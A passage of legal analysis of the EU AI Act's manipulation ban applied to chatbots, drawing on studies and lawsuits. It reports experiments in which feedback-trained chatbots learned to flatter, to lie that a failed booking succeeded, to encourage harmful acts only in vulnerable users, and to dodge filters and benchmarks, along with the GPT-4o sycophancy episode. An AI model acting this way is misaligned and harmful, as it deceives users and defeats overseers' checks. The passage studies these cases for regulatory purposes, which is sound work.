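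Still, his example raises a real difficulty, because a developer who designs a chatbot to be warm has not necessarily designed it to undermine anyone's autonomy. A chatbot that mirrors its users also doesn't steer them all in one direction, since the same chatbot would have reinforced a cheerful user's good mood. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited the man's despair and did not merely reflect it, and knowing what the chatbot's training had rewarded would help to show this.

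### How approval becomes a target

A language model first learns to predict text, including novels and arguments in which people manipulate each other. Carroll and colleagues, whom the Commission cites on this point in paragraph 69, note that developers cannot easily filter out such passages because manipulation is often subtle.

The next stage usually involves *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge the model's answers, the developer builds a reward function that predicts their judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers with a high predicted reward. This procedure rewards answers that win approval, whether they are good or only sound good. A confident tone may earn high ratings even when the facts are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reports the criticism that such training has given chatbots a "people-pleasing persona", which apologises,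 avoids offence and makes up answers to spare the user's feelings. No engineer has to intend this for it to happen, as long as the people giving feedback prefer such answers slightly more often than not.

Companies can also train a model on ratings from its own users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button under a reply. These ratings are free and reflect what customers like. But users may tell the model about their jobs, marriages and illnesses, which paid raters normally don't do. The model can therefore learn which replies get good ratings from a particular kind of person.

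### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on such ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training and behaved almost entirely properly in most of their tests. Language models played the users, because experiments on real people would have been costly and, for topics like these, ethically doubtful. The procedure had four steps:

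1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with a user and a request.
2. The chatbot answered, and a simulated user reacted with approval or disapproval.
3. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.
4. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

The situations fell into four groups, which the team had chosen because it expected trouble there.

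| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip with a tool that failed | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice to somebody undecided about a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Play down the risks so that the user went ahead |
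| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models from Google with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users there independent-minded and only a minority gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else properly. It did so even when these users were not explicitly described as gullible. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) gave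 the example of Pedro, a simulated user whose drug addiction was recorded in the chatbot's memory.

The team then tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, but this helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. That is harder to catch, because a traveller eventually finds out she has no ticket but may never suspect the advice about the weather in New York.

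Standard tests also missed much of the harm. The trained chatbots often scored about as well as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. The added safety examples improved some scores but did not make the therapy chatbot less harmful.

The 2% result is the most relevant to the ban, because a chatbot that encourages one kind of user and sensibly advises another does not seem to manipulate by accident. Even so, a company that produced such a chatbot through careless training would escape the ban on the strictest reading of "purposefully", though probably not on the Commission's reading if the other conditions were met.

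The experiment does not show how common such behaviour is in commercial chatbots. The simulated users may have been easier to please than real ones, and the researchers call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. But they argue that even a small share of real users with similar habits could be enough to produce the behaviour. They also cite another team's study with human raters, which found that training could teach models to convince people of wrong answers.

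### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon supplied an example from a product in everyday use. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that the chatbot had begun to praise them extravagantly, and within days OpenAI restored an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective.

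In a statement copied to its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After a longer review, the company concluded that it should test for problems of behaviour and personality as it would for any other safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

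None of this proves a breach of Article 5, which had applied for less than three months at the time. A regulator would still have needed to find distorted decisions and significant harm. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone intended the model to flatter users, and the company's quick withdrawal of the update is the sort of mitigating measure that the Commission asks for. But since April 2025, companies that train on user ratings have had public notice that this can produce a flattering model, which makes it harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen it.

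OpenAI's remedies carry their own risks. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation. Carroll and colleagues had warned two years earlier that training for long-term results gives a system more opportunity to manipulate, since it can shift a person's habits over many small steps. (Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.) Personalisation relies on the same kind of information that let the experimental chatbot identify the vulnerable 2% of users. A company can still adopt these remedies, but it needs to check for manipulation that works more slowly or affects only some users.

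### Four questions about a system

If a system's own aim can bring it under the ban, regulators need a way to identify that aim without claiming to know the system's mental states. Carroll and colleagues address cases in which a system manipulates people although its designers did not intend it to. They describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to identify incentives is to draw a diagram that connects the system's choices, the things those choices affect and the reward. Suppose a companion chatbot's training rewards long conversations. If one arrow runs from its reply to the user's guilt, and another from the guilt to the length of the conversation, the chatbot has an incentive to make users feel guilty. The diagram does not prove that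 the chatbot acts on this incentive. The method also depends on somebody choosing the right boxes and arrows, and in 2023 nobody had applied it to language models.

In the paper, a system *intends* a behaviour if observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. This definition distinguishes systematic behaviour from chance and doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Carroll and colleagues discuss another definition, which Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, modelled on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because nobody can directly read how the model represents the world. A more practical test is to change the circumstances so that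 the influence no longer benefits the system. If the behaviour changes accordingly, it was probably serving an objective.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed, but the question may prompt them to say they did. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, and they class influence as coercion when people notice it but do not accept it. The ban is broader on this point because it does not require the influence to be covert.

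Establishing *harm* requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. This is difficult because people change anyway, and deciding which changes are harmful involves value judgements.

The experimental chatbot scores high on three of these axes. Its training rewarded manipulation, its behaviour varied with the user's vulnerability, and the traveller could not see that the booking had failed. The fourth, harm, is hypothetical because the users were simulated. User ratings also gave the GPT-4o update an incentive to flatter, but the flattery was too obvious to be very covert, and OpenAI's short account does not show whether the model flattered some users more than others.

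Of the four, only harm is a separate condition of the ban. Incentive does not appear in Article 5, but it is probably the most useful to a regulator, because a company has to specify what its training rewards.

### What could prove intent, or stand in for it

Direct proof of intent would probably come from documents. Standing instructions that tell a companion chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving would satisfy even the strictest reading of the law. An internal message showing that a company chose one version of a chatbot over another because lonely users found it harder to stop using might also be enough. Public material will rarely contain such explicit evidence, as the Commission recognises in paragraph 82, so the case may depend on the authorities' powers to obtain internal records. Such evidence would be valuable even if the law did not require intent. The legal scholar Lauren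 Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, found that American courts treat intent as key evidence of deceptive trading even where the statute does not require it.

If no document records a plan to manipulate users, the reward signals used in training are the main evidence. A regulator would want to know whether the company rewarded approval, time spent or purchases, who gave the ratings, and what information the model had about those people. A reward for time spent does not prove manipulation, since users also stay with a chatbot that helps them. It is stronger evidence if the same training run made the chatbot guilt-trip users more often.

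A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues let their therapy chatbot write private notes before it answered. The notes nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and rarely contained an openly harmful motive. Other research has found that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Incriminating notes would therefore support a case against the provider but not prove it, and the provider would not be cleared just because the notes were benign.

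Test results that a company knew about and ignored may be the best substitute for intent, because they show that it could foresee the harm and failed to act. The European Commission reasons similarly about the exploitation ban in paragraph 110. It says that providers who know their systems unlawfully discriminate against people in a specific social or economic situation are exploiting those people if they are aware of the likely significant harm and take no appropriate corrective action.

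Good results on standard benchmarks are a weaker defence than they appear, because the benchmarks detected so little in the experiment. A better test would give the chatbot the same request from two users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem, using conversations like those in its training. Probably only the company has those conversations. A company that trains on its users' approval and has never run such a test will struggle to argue that the resulting manipulation was unforeseeable.

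## Material distortion of behaviour and how it could be shown

A chatbot can flatter, lie or play on guilt without breaching the manipulation ban, because the third condition requires the technique to have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" somebody's behaviour. This phrase takes most of its meaning from consumer law, which has used it for more than twenty years. Material distortion is harder to measure than to define, but recent experiments on persuasion show what kind of evidence is possible.

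### Impairment, decision and the people affected

The technique must first appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which the European Commission takes to mean a substantial reduction of that ability. In its view, an informed decision requires understanding the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Hardly any chatbot users understand how the system might affect their behaviour, so a regulator would do better to ask what understanding the technique took away than whether the user's understanding was complete.

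The impairment must then cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Impairment and a changed decision can each occur without the other. Suppose a customer has already chosen the car that a chatbot recommends. If the chatbot lies to her about a rival's car, it impairs her understanding but does not change her decision. If it truthfully tells her that her favourite failed a crash test and she chooses another car, it has changed her decision by improving her understanding.

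The statute does not specify a baseline for the word "otherwise". In its passage on deception, the Commission asks what would have happened if people had not interacted with the AI system. That baseline would also count the effects of a chatbot's honest advice. It is fairer to compare the chatbot with the same chatbot without the suspect technique, since the ban is on techniques.

The article covers distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". It sets no minimum number of people and does not mention a typical person, so on its wording one badly misled user is enough.

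### A changed belief without a changed act

A changed belief alone is probably not enough for the prohibition to apply, because the article also requires a decision, and the significant harm must follow from the distorted behaviour. Suppose a chatbot uses false claims to convince a man that his blood-pressure tablets are poison, but he keeps taking them because his wife insists. His ability to make an informed decision is already impaired, since the Commission includes "opinion- and belief-formation" in what a technique can distort, but he has not changed what he does.

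This excludes less than it seems to. The wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), under which a decision not to act counts as a decision. If the AI Act follows the directive here, leaving the tablets in the drawer or not calling a doctor would also count. And if a likely distortion is enough, as the Commission believes, a regulator could argue that the man will probably stop taking the tablets once his wife is away. It would need evidence for that, because people often change their minds without changing their behaviour.

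### The wording from consumer law

The directive prohibits unfair practices by traders towards consumers, such as misleading advertising and aggressive selling. Under its definition, a trader materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour if its conduct appreciably reduces their "ability to make an informed decision" and so leads them to a "transactional decision" that they would otherwise have made differently or not at all. Transactional decisions concern whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or whether to exercise a contractual right. The AI Act repeats the definition almost word for word but drops the references to consumers, economic behaviour and transactions. Its version therefore also covers a decision to leave a husband, join a militia or stop taking medicine. (The directive is still in force, though there is a proposal to replace it.)

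The directive prohibits practices that distort behaviour or are "likely to" do so, so an authority need not prove that any consumer's behaviour changed. The legislators did not copy this wording into the manipulation ban, where "reasonably likely" qualifies only the harm. The Commission nevertheless interprets the ban, by analogy with the directive, as also covering likely distortion. In its view, a technique need only be capable of distorting behaviour, provided that the circumstances, scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects supply enough evidence of this.

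The Commission's reading is probably the better one, because the ban also applies to placing a system on the market, when the system may have no users whose behaviour it could have distorted. If only actual distortion counted, that part of the ban would apply to hardly anyone except providers whose objective was to distort behaviour. A company could still object that the legislators used the word "likely" later in the same sentence and could have used it here too.

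Under the directive, the benchmark for whether a practice is likely to distort behaviour is the *average consumer*, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to recital 18, courts and authorities use their own judgement, not a statistical test, to determine how a typical consumer would react. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children, they consider the average member of that group. They do the same if a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group whose infirmity, age or credulity makes it particularly vulnerable, as long as the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The Commission applies this benchmark to the AI Act as the "average" individual within a targeted group.

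### Compass Banca and the biased consumer

Real consumers make systematic errors of judgement, known as cognitive biases. On 14 November 2024, in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), the Court of Justice ruled on whether the average consumer can also have such biases.

*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes a dispute over how the Italian bank Compass Banca sold insurance alongside personal loans. When customers signed for a loan, the bank also presented them with an insurance policy that covered risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the policy, but the Italian competition authority found that the bank's framing made the two offers look inseparable. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. When the bank proposed other commitments instead, the authority rejected them and fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive commercial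 practice. The case reached Italy's Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should be understood as more than *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory.

The Court did not adopt that term. It held that the definition of the average consumer already allows for cognitive biases, because a person who is only "reasonably" observant and circumspect can have them. But the risk of a bias does not make a practice unfair unless an authority has "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects the average consumer enough to materially distort his behaviour. A practice is also not unfair if it would distort only the behaviour of people less circumspect than the average. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, adds that offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not always aggressive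 or unfair, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. However, an authority may impose a cooling-off period once it has established that a particular trader's practice is unfair.

In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański reads the judgment as allowing courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert are more reserved, calling the judgment a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold. They expect national courts to disagree about when a distortion is duly established.

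The Commission cites *Compass Banca* in its passage on the average consumer, so authorities will probably take the ruling into account under the AI Act. The ruling helps them because a company cannot argue that a reasonable user would have seen through the chatbot's charm. But an authority cannot rely only on textbook psychology, such as the well-known fact that curiosity keeps people listening. The experiment described earlier, in which a companion chatbot's promise of "one more thing" made people stay longer, is much closer to what the Court requires because it measured the effect of a particular message in a particular situation.

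### When every user reads a different text

The average-consumer test works best when everyone sees the same message, such as a poster or a label. A judge can read the poster and ask how a typical person would take it. A chatbot writes new text for each user and adapts it to what they have said about themselves, so the judge has no common message to assess in this way.

The average user's reaction may also hide the problem. In one of Williams and colleagues' training runs, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable 2% of simulated users. An average user would have noticed nothing wrong, and neither would a judge imagining that user's conversation.

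The directive's rule on vulnerable groups solves only part of this problem. It requires a clearly identifiable group, but a chatbot may respond to a pattern that nobody has named, such as writing late at night and apologising a lot. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars want the law to treat vulnerability as a universal condition, because digital services can infer, amplify or create weaknesses in anyone. The Court did not take up this idea in *Compass Banca*.

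The Commission lets an authority examine a case from the perspective of specific individuals if the average perspective proves difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. The statute supports this exception, since it refers to "a person". The exception avoids the difficulty with the legal standard but leaves a difficulty of proof, because nobody can observe what the person would have done after a different conversation.

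### How far open argument moves people

Researchers get around this by randomly assigning people to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. If the groups' opinions or choices then differ by more than chance would explain, the persuasion caused the difference.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a written conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Some talked to an AI model or a human arguing for the position, while a control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. Compared with the control group, AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary members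 of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had three weeks' notice.

AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

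The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested giving separately because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations dense with information, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at moving people to political action. A regulator therefore cannot infer that a chatbot changed people's behaviour from evidence that it changed their opinions.

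### How far covert steering moves people

The participants in these experiments took part in conversations whose only purpose was to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what the ban describes, a chatbot that steers people while they use it for other things. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who first used it for four weeks to become familiar with it.

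For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without these instructions, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

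Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers converted these results into votes on an imagined ballot proposal, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert steering by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

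The effect was weak partly because users seldom encountered the steering. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten users in that group never encountered it, even after the team added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. To estimate the effect on users who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided the effect on the whole group (0.034 standard deviations) by the increase in exposure that the hidden instructions had produced (51 percentage points). The result is about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments therefore had little effect even on users who received them, perhaps because they typically took up 54 words in a conversation about something else.

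The treated users were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could steer users more forcefully or train its model to persuade. The researchers tried neither, but they expect more forceful steering to be easier to detect.

Covert steering can work much better when people ask the chatbot for advice on the very choice the company wants to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book from it.

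| How the system treated sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

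Accuracy was low mainly because most people noticed no bias, and the researchers scored them as zero. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the promotion's effect. Labelling an advertisement may therefore remove the deception but leave most of the influence in place.

Salvi and colleagues also tested something close to the statutory question. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the three groups whose chatbot had promoted the books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. This suggests that few people regretted their choice, but it does not show that they would have made the same choice without the steering, since people can come to like a book they would not have picked. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test of that. The experiment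 does not test the harm condition, because choosing the wrong book rarely causes significant harm.

### Why a large effect can be lawful

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation had by far the larger effect, yet the covert steering is more likely to be unlawful. The Commission places lawful persuasion outside the concept of material distortion. The directive similarly allows marketing that influences consumers' behaviour without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A voter who changes her mind because a chatbot gave her relevant facts and reasons has used the ability that the ban protects. A large effect therefore does not by itself show that a technique distorted behaviour.

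This argument assumes that the facts are true. A chatbot that openly argues a case with invented statistics may still be using a deceptive technique. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, yet whether participants felt that their partner had lied barely depended on how many of the partner's claims were false. The researchers also did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so even this persuasion was not fully transparent.

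The sheer number of claims is harder to assess. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than most people can weigh in a quarter of an hour. Perhaps each claim gives the listener another reason, or a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to her. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would come closer to bypassing their judgement. The data do not show which explanation is right. A court would probably still hesitate to call a large number of accurate arguments a distortion.

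### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot secretly favours an expensive loan because the lender pays the chatbot's provider for each customer. The provider turns this bias on for 100,000 randomly chosen users and leaves it off for another 100,000. Without the bias, 20% of users take out the loan, and with it 23% do.

The steered group therefore takes out 3,000 more loans, 23,000 instead of 20,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points, or 2,600 to 3,400 loans, so chance is not a plausible explanation in groups of this size. The trial shows that the steer caused extra borrowing.

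The trial does not reveal which of the 23,000 borrowers the steer affected. If the steer deterred nobody, 20,000 of them would have borrowed anyway and 3,000 borrowed because of it, so the probability that it caused any one borrower's decision is 3,000 / 23,000, or 13%. But some users may have sensed the bias and turned down a loan they would otherwise have taken. If 2,000 did so, the steer must have persuaded 5,000 others to borrow to produce the same total, and the probability rises to 5,000 / 23,000, or 22%. The trial measures only the difference between the number persuaded and the number deterred, so 13% is the minimum, sampling error aside.

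Larger effects support stronger conclusions about individuals. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted sponsored books, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first. By the same calculation, at least (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2, or 56%, of those who chose a sponsored book under active promotion would not have chosen one under neutral listing. Unlike the 13% figure, this is enough if a court asks what is more likely than not.

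The total can also hide who is affected. Suppose the loan steer works only on 5,000 users who have told the chatbot about their debts, and raises borrowing among them from 20% (1,000 loans) to 80% (4,000 loans). The other 95,000 still borrow at the old rate and take out 19,000 loans. The total is again 23,000, but the average user is unaffected, while at least three quarters of the borrowers in the small group took the loan because of the steer. To find this out, somebody has to break the results down by what the chatbot knew about its users.

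Counting loans does not measure impairment, so the provider or a regulator would also have to ask users in both groups what the loan costs, what alternatives they have, and whether anyone paid for the recommendation. If the steered users know less, the steering has probably impaired their ability to decide. If they know just as much, the 3,000 extra loans may result from persuasion.

### What each reading of the text would require

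The evidence that an authority needs depends on which part of the statutory wording it relies on:

| Reading | What the authority must show | What the loan trial contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of distorting behaviour | The provider, the deployer or the system itself aimed to distort decisions | Possible evidence of the aim, if the provider saw the extra loans and kept the hidden steer |
| Likely effect on the average individual | The steer is capable of appreciably impairing a typical user's decision | Some support, but a rise of 3 points lets the provider argue that the typical user was unmoved |
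| Effect on a group | Impaired decisions led people in the group to borrow when they otherwise would not have | Proof of extra borrowing, but not of impairment |
| Effect on a specific person | This borrower's ability to decide was impaired, and she would not otherwise have taken the loan | A minimum probability of 13% |

Showing that a chatbot changed a specific person's decision also requires evidence from her own conversation. The evidence would be strong if she wrote that she had decided against borrowing, the chatbot then falsely told her that the loan was interest-free, and she signed ten minutes later. An authority could also have the provider rerun the conversation with the steering removed, much as Velez and colleagues replayed old conversations to see how often their hidden instructions would have led the chatbot to bring up basic income. A replay shows what the chatbot would have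 written, but not how she would have responded.

To show that a chatbot materially distorts the average individual's behaviour, an authority could draw on published experiments and model providers' own evaluations. Given what *Compass Banca* requires, it would still have to explain why the results apply to the chatbot in question and its users.

The group reading suits chatbots best, because a randomised trial can prove an effect on a group even if every conversation was different. The trial would still work as evidence if, as a provider might argue, a group is only a number of persons and the authority must show a distorted decision for each of them. It proves that roughly 3,000 such decisions exist, and although nobody can say whose they are, Article 5 does not require an authority to name the people affected. If the authority can also show that the steer impaired those people's understanding,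 that should be enough to establish material distortion. The trial alone would not be enough for a particular borrower seeking compensation.

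## Significant harm and its cause

In the loan example, hidden steering led people to take out 3,000 loans they would otherwise not have taken. The manipulation ban would apply only if that borrowing caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm to borrowers may have ranged from overpaying by a few euros a month to losing their homes. The Act does not define significant harm, so for now the Guidelines offer the most detailed account of which harms qualify.

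### Kinds of harm

The European Commission names physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and treats the last two together:

- *Physical harm* is injury to life or health, or damage to property. One example is a chatbot that encourages users to hurt themselves or to attack a minority.
- *Psychological harm* is damage to mental health or emotional well-being. It can build up unnoticed and is hard to measure.
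- *Financial and economic harm* includes lost money, financial exclusion and economic instability. One example is a chatbot that sells fraudulent products.

These harms often occur together. Compulsive use of an app can make someone anxious and then damage their sleep and health. The Commission wants authorities to assess the combined effect. It mentions harm to society only as something that may compound the other types of harm.

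The harm has to follow from the distorted behaviour, so showing that a chatbot's insults made a user depressed is not enough. A regulator would look for something the user did as a result, such as dropping her friends or stopping her treatment.

### When harm is significant

The Commission takes its factors for judging whether harm is significant from other EU laws, citing two Court of Justice judgments on the protection of natural sites. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

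| Factor | What makes harm more significant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Objective, observable effects, or several kinds of harm at once | A user stops taking insulin and ends up in hospital |
| Context and accumulation | The person's existing state, and acts that add up | A man already in debt borrows again every month |
| Scale and intensity | Many people affected, or strong effects | The same false medical advice persuades thousands |
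| Vulnerability | Victims who are more susceptible, especially children | A dare that an adult would ignore sends a child onto a roof |
| Duration and reversibility | Long-lasting or permanent effects | A user can return a book but cannot undo a resignation |

Deaths, serious injuries and the destruction of property count as significant harm, as does the harm from systems that encourage people to commit crimes or hurt themselves. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not, but they may if they affect children or a very large number of people.

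The Commission also weighs harm against benefit, although the statute does not mention doing so. In its example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The users suffer some stress and discomfort, but the gain to their health outweighs it, so the ban does not apply. A companion app's provider might likewise argue that the comfort its chatbot gives outweighs the dependence. The comparison would be weak, because the smokers' discomfort is temporary and the therapeutic chatbot serves no hidden purpose beyond their health.

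Paragraph 93 of the Guidelines calls for a comprehensive approach to harm that includes indirect and systemic effects, and cites the EU treaty article on environmental policy in support. Paragraph 57, however, calls for a narrow reading of the prohibitions. The firmest limit is in paragraph 91, which requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case".

### What "reasonably likely" means

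An authority can act before anyone is harmed, but it must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to significant harm. This link is judged objectively and in the light of scientific knowledge. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion, but does not explain whether that would help the provider or the authority.

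It is also unclear whether harm must be likely for each user or only for at least one user. Suppose a chatbot's encouragement gives each of 100,000 vulnerable users an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal decision. That outcome remains very unlikely for any one of them, but the expected number of extra deaths across the group is 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. If the users' decisions are independent, the probability of at least one extra death is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or more than 99.99%.

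The Commission's example of the well-being chatbot supports assessing harm across the group, since the test there is whether "certain users" will follow the dangerous advice. Product safety law takes the same approach, treating a faulty brake as dangerous even if most drivers never have an accident. But for a chatbot with a billion users, even a minute risk per person makes some harm almost certain. Foreseeability and the provider's precautions would then have to be the main limits on the ban.

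### Harms that conversations can cause

Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and the Commission accepts that the timing of the harm does not matter if the harm is reasonably likely. But dependence consists of many small decisions to keep talking. If a chatbot's guilt trips keep a user talking for an extra ten minutes a day, she loses about 61 hours in a year. That is a lot of time, but probably not significant harm. The case is much stronger if she has also lost her job, her sleep or her friends.

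Severity is easier to show when a chatbot reinforces delusions. On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs allege deaths by suicide, as well as delusional disorders that led to involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt. Any of these could be significant harm. Causation is harder to show, because some people develop delusions without a chatbot, and a delusion can lead a person to use the chatbot more. A regulator would need to show that the chatbot's replies changed what the person did, for instance by persuading them to spend their savings on an imaginary invention.

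Small losses spread over many people probably do not count as significant harm. If a sales bot tricks a million customers out of €30 each, it takes €30 million, but no customer loses a significant amount. The Commission insists on material effects on individuals, so scale can make a harm more serious but apparently cannot replace individual harm, although a regulator could point out that Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a "group of persons". Repeated small losses to one person can add up, however. A customer who loses €30 a week for three years loses €4,680, which could be significant for somebody on a low income.

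A changed political view is not in itself one of the listed harms. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the ban with the EU's data protection law, which restricts certain automated decisions if they have a "significant effect" on people. It argues that profiling voters for political targeting could have such an effect without causing significant harm. The Commission lists only the "main types" of harm, so someone could argue that a manipulated vote is another type. For a safer case, an authority would need to show a further consequence, such as violence by a user whom the chatbot had radicalised.

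Article 5(1)(a) expressly covers harm to "another person", so the victim need not be the chatbot's user. Several cases outside the EU show what this could involve. In one that Krook cites, a chatbot assured Jaswant Singh Chail, a British man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, that he was not mad and would succeed. He never reached her, but likely harm would be enough to meet the ban's harm requirement.

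Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate has sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). If the estate's allegations are true, the harm to Adams came through her son's distorted behaviour, as the ban requires.

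Other suits include some claims that fit the ban and some that fall outside it. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports that they also allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the shooter's account to the authorities, and that OpenAI disputes this. Failing to alert the authorities may be negligent, but it is not a technique that distorts the user's behaviour.

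OpenAI argues in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker under the ban, because a breach probably depends on whether a provider could foresee this kind of harm, not the particular attack.

### Is the threshold too high?

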